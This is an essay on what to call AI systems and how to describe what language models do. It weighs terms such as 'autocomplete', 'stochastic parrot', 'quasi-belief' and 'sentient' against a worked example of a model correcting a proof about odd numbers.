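The old name's use in research and law also supports keeping it. McCarthy founded Stanford's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1963, the journal *Artificial Intelligence* dates from 1970, and the European and American statutes use the name too. A lawyer checking whether an old rule covers a new product can search for it. Even the order on "Super Intelligence" relies on the legal definition of "artificial intelligence".

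Competing names can also divide people who do the same work. *Why I don't like the term "AI"*, a blog post by a games researcher, describes a field in which some people insisted on separating "computational intelligence" from "artificial intelligence". This mainly led to two conferences that attracted the same people and a journal that used both names, as "CI/AI". The researcher is "partial to" "synthetic" but objects more strongly to "intelligence", arguing that its use in computing favors the idea of the lone genius and undervalues collaboration.

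Renaming is much easier when few people use the old name. Philosophers had used "utility monster" for an imaginary being that gets far more well-being out of resources than anyone else. Shulman and Bostrom thought the phrase potentially offensive to beings that might one day exist, so they wrote "super-beneficiary" instead. They had to persuade only a small group of specialists, and no laws or degree courses needed changing.

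Long use doesn't prove that a name is good. *AI is not AI is not AI* notes that physicists still say "atom", which once meant "indivisible", and "Hubble's constant", which isn't constant. But physicists learn what those words mean before they rely on them, while most people meet AI through products and films. *Thoughts on "It's OK to call it Artificial Intelligence"*, a reply to Willison, points out that people already have expectations of AI from science fiction. Willison quotes the programmer Glyph Lefkowitz, who thinks that some marketers and executives use "AI" because it confuses people, leading investors to expect enormous profits and customers to expect it to solve their problems. Lefkowitz also says that a company that avoids the term will struggle, since the public, the press and its competitors all use it.

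A new adjective would not remove that confusion for long. If "synthetic intelligence" became the usual name, the same companies would put it on the same products. Pauketat's suggestion to use several terms side by side seems more promising. A committee drafting rules for both chatbots and brain organoids could write "synthetic", and one worried about voters being copied could write "digital", while degree courses and statutes kept "artificial intelligence".

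## Describing what AI systems do without "autocomplete" or "sentient"

A committee that has chosen a name for these systems still needs verbs for what they do. Suppose we ask a language model to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even. It writes both numbers as 2k + 1, adds them to get 4k + 2, and concludes that the sum is even. Then it writes "Wait", writes that using the same k assumes the two numbers are equal, and starts again with 2j + 1 and 2k + 1. This time it gets 2(j + k + 1), which is even for any two odd numbers.

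Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin describe two opposite errors. "Artificial mind blindness" is dismissing a system's psychological organisation because the system isn't alive, as when someone who thinks of the model as autocomplete says that it only continued the text in a likely way. "Artificial mind projection" is inferring a human-like inner life from fluent behaviour alone, as when someone who thinks the model is sentient imagines a moment of doubt before the "Wait".

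### The case for mechanical words

In 1976, McDermott advised programmers to use meaningless labels because he worried that they were fooling themselves. One name he criticized was General Problem Solver, which Newell and Simon had given to a program that solved puzzles. He thought the name had caused needless excitement and suggested "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher" instead. That name doesn't imply that the program can solve problems in general, and it gives other programmers some idea of how the program works.

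Ordinary grammar can mislead in the same way. In "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb presents ChatGPT as a speaker, and speakers usually mean something by their words. Freire and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers make themselves the subject and write that they observed a certain score in the outputs. They also relay a proposal by Kambhampati and colleagues to call a model's written steps "intermediate computations" rather than "thoughts". Applied to our proof, that phrase doesn't imply that "Wait" recorded a moment of doubt.

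The best-known phrase for playing down what language models do is "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means involving chance), which Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues introduced in 2021. They argued that a model's text expresses no intention to communicate, because training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener, and that readers supply the meaning. In an earlier thought experiment by Bender and Alexander Koller, a clever octopus listens in on messages between two stranded people, learns to predict their replies, and eventually impersonates one of them. The impersonation fails when a good reply depends on something the octopus could never observe.

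Bender now applies a similar argument to reasoning. Claims that models can reason rest on their scores on a limited set of test questions. Without a theory of how a model gets its answers, she says, testers may be mistaking the repeated output of likely words for reasoning. Asking for such a theory is fair, and studies of how models work internally, such as the one on how Claude adds, have begun to provide parts of one.

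*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*, by Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye, goes further, arguing that words have literal meaning only if whoever produces them has the right kind of intentions, which language models can't plausibly have. But it accepts that the outputs seem meaningful and that people can learn truths from them. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) takes the other side, and discusses a doctor who accidentally says something they don't mean. The doctor's words still seem to have their usual meaning in English, and a chatbot's words could too. A student could learn the corrected proof from the model whichever side is right.

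Other critics want to replace the name as well as the verbs. In 2019 Stefano Quintarelli, an Italian technologist and former member of parliament, proposed "Systematic Approaches to Learning Algorithms and Machine Inferences", or SALAMI. He then asked whether SALAMI could have emotions or develop a personality. The questions sound absurd, as he intended, because salami is a sausage, but the joke provides no evidence against the idea that AI systems could have emotions or personalities.

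The Center on Privacy and Technology at Georgetown University's law school announced in 2022 that it would stop using "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "machine learning" in its own work. Its director, Emily Tucker, promised that the centre would describe each technology specifically, name the companies behind it, point out where secrecy made the technology hard to understand, and attribute actions only to people. Instead of writing that AI recognises faces, the centre might write that a company used a huge collection of photos to train software to match them. This is a good rule for a privacy group, whose readers want to know who is responsible, but it is less helpful for our proof. Nobody at the company wrote the corrected line or knew that the model would write it, so a sentence about the company's staff leaves out the event we want to describe.

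Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans suggested in 2025 that we think of large models as cultural and social technologies. As Freire and colleagues explain, such a model gives people access to a vast body of human information, as a library does, and also reorganises it, as markets and bureaucracies do. On this view, the correction in our example draws on all the mathematicians who have written down proofs and pointed out each other's mistakes. That is surely where the model's skill came from, but we would still need to explain how the model can check an unpublished proof, which a library can't do.

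### What "autocomplete" leaves out

The psychologist Gary Marcus has called language models "little more than autocomplete on steroids". Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, collect several such remarks and object to the "little more than". Showing that a model continues text doesn't show that it does nothing else. They point out that a van Gogh painting is plant pigment suspended in oil and also a work of art.

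Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call the same mistake the "redescription fallacy". People who make it ignore the training that comes after next-word prediction, and they confuse the task that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does. A pupil whose teacher only ever sets fill-in-the-blank exercises might learn a lot of history or just memorise the answers, and "she fills in blanks" would be true either way.

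"Autocomplete" correctly describes the model's first training task and the form of its output, which appears one token at a time. But a person typing a letter also produces one character at a time. The word doesn't describe what the model learned during training or how it chooses the next token. It applies equally well to a phone keyboard, which couldn't have corrected our proof, so it can't explain the difference between the keyboard and the model.

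Predicting text can involve many skills. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, point out that continuing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is an exercise in logic. A model might learn some logic from such examples or just a shortcut, and we have to test the model to find out which.

Researchers have studied how language models handle grammar. A sentence that begins "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are", although the nearest noun is singular. Millière and Buckner describe models trained only on sentences whose subjects were right next to their verbs. These models still chose the correct verb when many words separated the two. In another study, researchers erased information about singular and plural from a model's internal activity, and its grammar got worse, which suggests that it had been using that information.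 Freire and colleagues describe a small model that Li and colleagues trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It developed an internal record of the board, and when the researchers altered that record, the model's moves changed. The word "autocomplete" would apply equally to a model that had memorised common sequences of moves and kept no record of the board.

A better sceptical argument is that models repeat what they have memorised, like a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block that holds conversations by looking up every reply in a huge table. Millière and Buckner reply that models memorise some passages, but that their capacity to do so is limited and they also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. A stronger argument is that models succeed only on problems similar to ones they have seen, and often fail when someone changes the wording.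 We can test this claim. In our example, the proof about odd numbers is in many textbooks, and the mistake probably is too, so this correction is only weak evidence that the model can check proofs in general.

Grzankowski and colleagues also argue that a mechanical explanation should replace a mental one only if the two conflict and the mechanical one is better. "It is only multiplying tables of numbers" doesn't obviously conflict with "it is checking the proof", just as "her neurons are firing" doesn't conflict with "she is checking the proof". They add that we can use "it predicts the next token" to explain any output afterwards, but not to work out which outputs to expect.

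That last point is a little unfair, since knowing how training works does help us predict some mistakes. Anyone who knew that models had learned from texts full of well-known riddles might have expected them to give the usual answer even after someone changed a crucial detail. Models also have trouble counting the letters in "strawberry" because they receive the word in chunks rather than letter by letter. These mechanical explanations are useful because they are more specific than "autocomplete".

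### Why "sentient" goes beyond the evidence

The mechanical explanation is strongest when a model talks about feelings, because, as Grzankowski and colleagues accept, training on people's reports could fully explain what it says. If a model writes a proof, we can check each line regardless of why the model wrote it, but we couldn't check a claim that its first version had made it uneasy. Comșa notes that models asked how they write have claimed to read a passage aloud to check its flow, which they can't have done.

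Freire and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that asked professional philosophers whether current AI systems were conscious. About 3 per cent said yes or leaned that way, and 82 per cent said no or leaned towards no. That was before ChatGPT, but a later survey of AI researchers, which they also cite, had similar results. Nobody has a test for consciousness, so these opinions aren't based on one. Butlin and colleagues have drawn up a list of signs to look for, based on the brain functions described in theories of human consciousness. One theory requires a "global workspace", which makes information available to many parts of a system at once. They concluded that current systems did not appear to be conscious but that engineers might build future ones that meet some of the conditions. As Comșa points out, the theories conflict, so the same machine could count as conscious under one and unconscious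 under another.

The list also relies on the assumption that the right computations are enough for consciousness, which the neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts. He argues that a machine could reproduce every function we associate with consciousness, but that this alone would not show that it experiences anything. Scientists with related views think experience may depend on metabolism, or on the way living things keep themselves alive, in which case a model could be extremely good at mathematics without feeling anything.

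Those who think computation is enough can reply that nobody has shown what metabolism adds. But Block pointed out in 1978 that their view has the strange consequence that a country itself might feel pain if all its people passed messages to one another in the pattern of neurons in a brain. Neither side has an experiment that would settle the matter. Seth's objection is therefore a good reason not to call a model sentient, but it doesn't prove the model isn't. Comșa thinks agnosticism is the only justified position.

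It may be easier to establish that an AI system believes something than that it feels something. Grzankowski and colleagues suggest that we can understand words such as "knows", "believes" and "wants" largely in terms of what a system does, and can sometimes apply them to language models on that basis. They recommend much more caution about conscious experience. We could then say that a model believes its first proof was incomplete without implying that it has feelings about the proof.

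### Treating a system as if it had a mind

One way to describe what an AI system does is to take what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the *intentional stance*. We assume that the system has certain beliefs and goals and acts sensibly on them, and use this to predict what it will do. Freire and colleagues give his example of a chess program, whose next move is much easier to predict by supposing that it wants to protect its queen than by tracing the electric currents in the computer. We can make this prediction without deciding whether the program really wants anything.

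McCarthy claimed in 1979 that even thermostats "can be said to have beliefs", as Frasca-Spada quotes in *Stream-of-consciousness thoughts on language and AI*. He wanted to attribute mental qualities to machines one at a time, without assuming that anything with a belief also has the rest of a mind.

Some philosophers, called interpretationists, hold that to have beliefs is to behave in ways that beliefs and desires explain well. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), by Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, applies this view to cases in which a model uses a name to refer to something new. A library can only pass on names that its authors have already given. Lederman and Mahowald think the easiest way to explain a model's new names is to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to it. They argue that anyone who thinks interpretationism might be correct should therefore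 become somewhat more confident that models have beliefs, though they don't claim that it is correct.

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan is more cautious. His paper *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) warns against using "knows", "believes" and "thinks" too freely, and advises people to keep reminding themselves how the systems work. His follow-up, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), argues that less caution is needed as systems become able to do more. A simple chatbot has no way to look and see whether a pot is full of water. A system that can process pictures, fetch web pages and run programs is closer to the creatures we normally say have beliefs, since what it finds out can change what it does.

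Shanahan and colleagues have also suggested describing a chatbot's conversation as role-play, in which the model plays a helpful assistant and we can describe the character's opinions as we would Hamlet's. Critics disagree about whether the character could have a mind of its own. The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks it could not, because several copies of a model may take turns producing one conversation, so there is no single lasting thing that could be the character. Keeling and Street (2026) dispute his argument. Shanahan has considered whether such characters might one day be conscious in an "exotic" way, very unlike people or animals. Comșa doubts that we could study this scientifically and thinks imagining it may be closer to poetry.

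### Quasi-beliefs, plain words and ghosts

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers describes chatbots as "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", so that he can use the intentional stance without arguing about what belief is. A system quasi-believes something if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes it. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers is only defining a new word, so other philosophers can accept his definition. When we say that "it" corrected a proof, he thinks we are referring to a quasi-agent that belongs to the thread of a single conversation, with its memory of what came before, and is neither the model's weights nor any particular computer.

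Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think we should change our theories instead of adding a prefix. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), they imagine a woman called Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a neural network has given her a credit score of 550. Lucie asks why the number means anything about her. The bank shows her the network's calculations, but these don't help, just as studying the fibres of a banknote would not explain why it is valuable. Cappelen and Dever argue that meaning, like the value of money, depends largely on a thing's history and on how people use it.

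Many philosophers already say this about human thought, but their theories often rely on facts about humans. For instance, they might say that Jones sees a snake, and not just a thin coloured shape, because his ancestors had to recognise snakes to survive. A neural network has no ancestors, so Cappelen and Dever want to "de-anthropocentrize" such theories by finding the general principle behind the human version. A network's training history might then explain what it represents, as evolution explains what Jones sees.

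In their 2025 book, they defend using plain mental words for AI systems. They argue that ChatGPT literally understands questions, has beliefs and wants things. They take no position on whether it is conscious, as Grzankowski and colleagues note. They start from what anyone can observe, such as ChatGPT answering when asked for the capital of France. They don't think bad mistakes count against their view, since small children also make things up and wander off mid-conversation, and nobody concludes that children have no minds.

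But observation is a risky place to start, because people who talked to ELIZA also thought they were observing understanding. Cappelen and Dever answer that this impression soon fades with ELIZA but lasts with ChatGPT. Freire and colleagues reply that a better program might just produce a longer-lasting illusion. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, rely less on impressions. They use studies of models' internal activity to argue that language models meet key conditions of each of the main philosophical theories of what it takes for one thing to represent another.

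In 2019, Henry Shevlin and Marta Halina asked AI researchers to be careful with "rich psychological terms", such as "awareness" and "understanding", and to use them consistently when comparing machines with people or animals. Psychologists who study animals have argued for decades about what a crow has to do before we credit it with understanding, and a computer scientist who borrows the word should at least know about those arguments. Under this rule, a researcher could say that a model understands a proof, but would first have to explain what would count as not understanding it.

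Other people have looked for new nouns. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said in 2025 that developers are building "ghosts" rather than animals, because the models come from imitating human writing and did not evolve. The image is a good reminder that the models have no bodies and that their material comes from people, but a ghost in a story is usually a dead person who still has feelings. Anthropic describes its model Claude as a new kind of entity in a January 2026 document about how it wants Claude to behave. It encourages Claude not to assume that memory or continuity must be the same for it as for a human. That avoids misleading comparisons, but it tells us very little about what Claude will do.

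### The corrected proof in different vocabularies

The table applies these vocabularies to the proof about odd numbers.

| Vocabulary | Description | Prediction | Suggests | Hides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | It produced likely words. | Its corrections will look like those in its training text. | Nothing checked the proof. | What the model learned |
| Intermediate computations | Later text replaced an earlier step. | Deleting that text may change the answer. | "Wait" need not express a thought. | That the new proof is better |
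| Cultural technology | It drew on people's ways of correcting proofs. | It will do best with well-known mistakes. | Mathematicians deserve much of the credit. | How it handles a new proof |
| Intentional stance | It acted as if it wanted a valid proof. | It will reject the same mistake elsewhere. | Nothing about its inner nature | How it works |
| Role-play | It played a careful mathematician. | If it plays a careless student, the mistake may stay. | The doubt was part of the act. | That the proof really is valid |
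| Quasi-belief | It quasi-believed that the first proof was incomplete. | It will reject the same mistake elsewhere. | It may have no real beliefs. | What a real belief would add |
| Plain mental words | It noticed its mistake. | It will reject the same mistake elsewhere. | It has beliefs and goals. | How unlike ours its methods may be |
| Ghost | An echo of human mathematicians corrected the proof. | Human-like and strange mistakes will occur together. | It may be haunted by feelings. | The later training on results |
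| New kind of entity | Something unfamiliar corrected the proof. | Hardly any | Comparisons with people may fail. | Which comparisons work |
| Sentient | It felt doubt and tried again. | Nothing more about proofs | It may be able to suffer. | That we have no good evidence of feeling |

The intentional stance, quasi-beliefs and plain mental words lead to the same prediction, so no experiment with proofs could show which of the three to use. But experiments could show whether any of them is better than "it produced the words of someone correcting a mistake".

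For example, we could give the model 100 flawed proofs and 100 sound ones, all on unfamiliar topics. Suppose it writes "Wait" and objects to 90 of the flawed proofs, but also to 85 of the sound ones. Only 90 of its 175 objections, or 51 per cent, would be justified, about what we would get by guessing. It would have learned how to write a correction but not when one is needed. If it objected to 90 flawed proofs and only 5 sound ones, 95 per cent of its objections would be justified, and "it notices mistakes" would be a good summary.

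We could then tell the model to play a careless student. If it left the mistake in, it might still have detected it, since a good mathematician could play the same part. We would have to end the role-play and ask whether the proof was sound. Researchers could also look inside the model for activity that represents the same letter being used for two numbers, suppress that activity, and see whether the correction disappears. They shouldn't rely on the model's own account of how it found the mistake, because Claude described carrying the 1 when it had added by another method.

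With these results we could write "it found 90 of 100 mistakes and wrongly objected to 5 sound proofs". Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin recommend a profile close to this. The sentence doesn't depend on any theory of mind, but it is too long for everyday use and covers only the proofs in the test. Most people would go back to "it notices mistakes" to say what the model will probably do with the next proof.

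### Does "quasi-" only postpone the question?

Chalmers says that quasi-beliefs are easy to have, and that even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape. In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) objects that the word then covers both ELIZA and modern chatbots, although talking to one is completely different from talking to the other. He thinks we will eventually have to find out whether a model has quasi-beliefs or real ones. He also observes that a model told to play a villain can reverse its apparent beliefs at once, which makes them look more like context-dependent predictions than beliefs. He prefers "predict" and "steer" to "believe" and "desire".

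Postponing a question is sometimes sensible, though. A programmer may need to know whether a model assumes it is writing for Windows or Linux, because the wrong assumption will produce a program that doesn't run, and the programmer can find this out without a theory of belief. The villain objection is also weaker than it seems, because some apparent beliefs survive a change of role. A model playing a villain who lies about the capital of France still has to use the information that the capital is Paris in order to lie. "Steer" has the same problem, since people steer cars on purpose.

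A more serious risk is that readers will misunderstand the prefix. Chalmers uses "quasi-belief" to leave open whether a model has real beliefs. But "quasi-" often means "not really", as in "quasi-scientific", so readers may conclude that he thinks the model has none. Writers who use the word should say which meaning they intend.

### Who benefits from neutral words?

Cautious language can benefit the companies that make these systems. If a model could suffer, customers who heard only about "intermediate computations" would have little reason to ask whether it did. The models may not raise the subject either. In March 2026, Comșa asked a Google model whether it was conscious. It said it was not, an answer she attributes to its training.

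Mental language can suit companies too. Freire and colleagues cite an experiment by Petersen and Almor in which describing AI as an agent or as an instrument changed how responsible people held the system or its creators for harm. Comșa cites another study that linked seeing a mind in AI with shifting moral responsibility onto it. A company that has sold a faulty product might benefit if customers say that the AI "decided" to do something. Anthropic's phrase "new kind of entity" could also serve the company's interests by making its product sound remarkable, though the description might still be right.

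No verb will suit everyone equally, but we can answer separately the questions that a single verb often combines. A report on an accident could say that the model chose the wrong dose, that the company had not tested the model on children, and that nobody knows whether it has experiences. The Georgetown centre's rule about naming companies works well here, as long as the report also describes what the model did.

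### Old readings of new words

Specialists often redefine an ordinary word while everyone else keeps using the old meaning. Frasca-Spada cites an AI paper that defines "belief" in passing as a "model of the environment". Another author says that an intelligent agent needs a "body", but means only some way of affecting its surroundings and being affected by them, which needn't be physical. A reader who missed the definition would imagine a robot. According to Frasca-Spada, the philosopher John Searle's argument that a computer can't understand Chinese was a reply to the paper in which McCarthy attributed beliefs to thermostats.

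Adding a qualifier to a word like "knowledge" doesn't always satisfy critics. Yildirim and Paul proposed that language models have "instrumental knowledge", meaning they have picked up statistical connections useful for prediction but lack a human kind of understanding. Freire and colleagues report that critics still called it "misguided and downright dangerous" to credit models with even this kind of knowledge, and insisted that models "don't know anything". Plain mechanical words can also mislead. Participants in a study by Inie and colleagues took "automatic pattern matching" to mean that a product didn't use AI.

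Writers who apply the words "believe", "notice" and "want" to machines will have to keep explaining what they mean, because the human meanings of those words will stay in use. "Computer" used to mean a person who did calculations for a living, and it lost that meaning partly because the job disappeared, whereas people will go on believing, noticing and wanting things.
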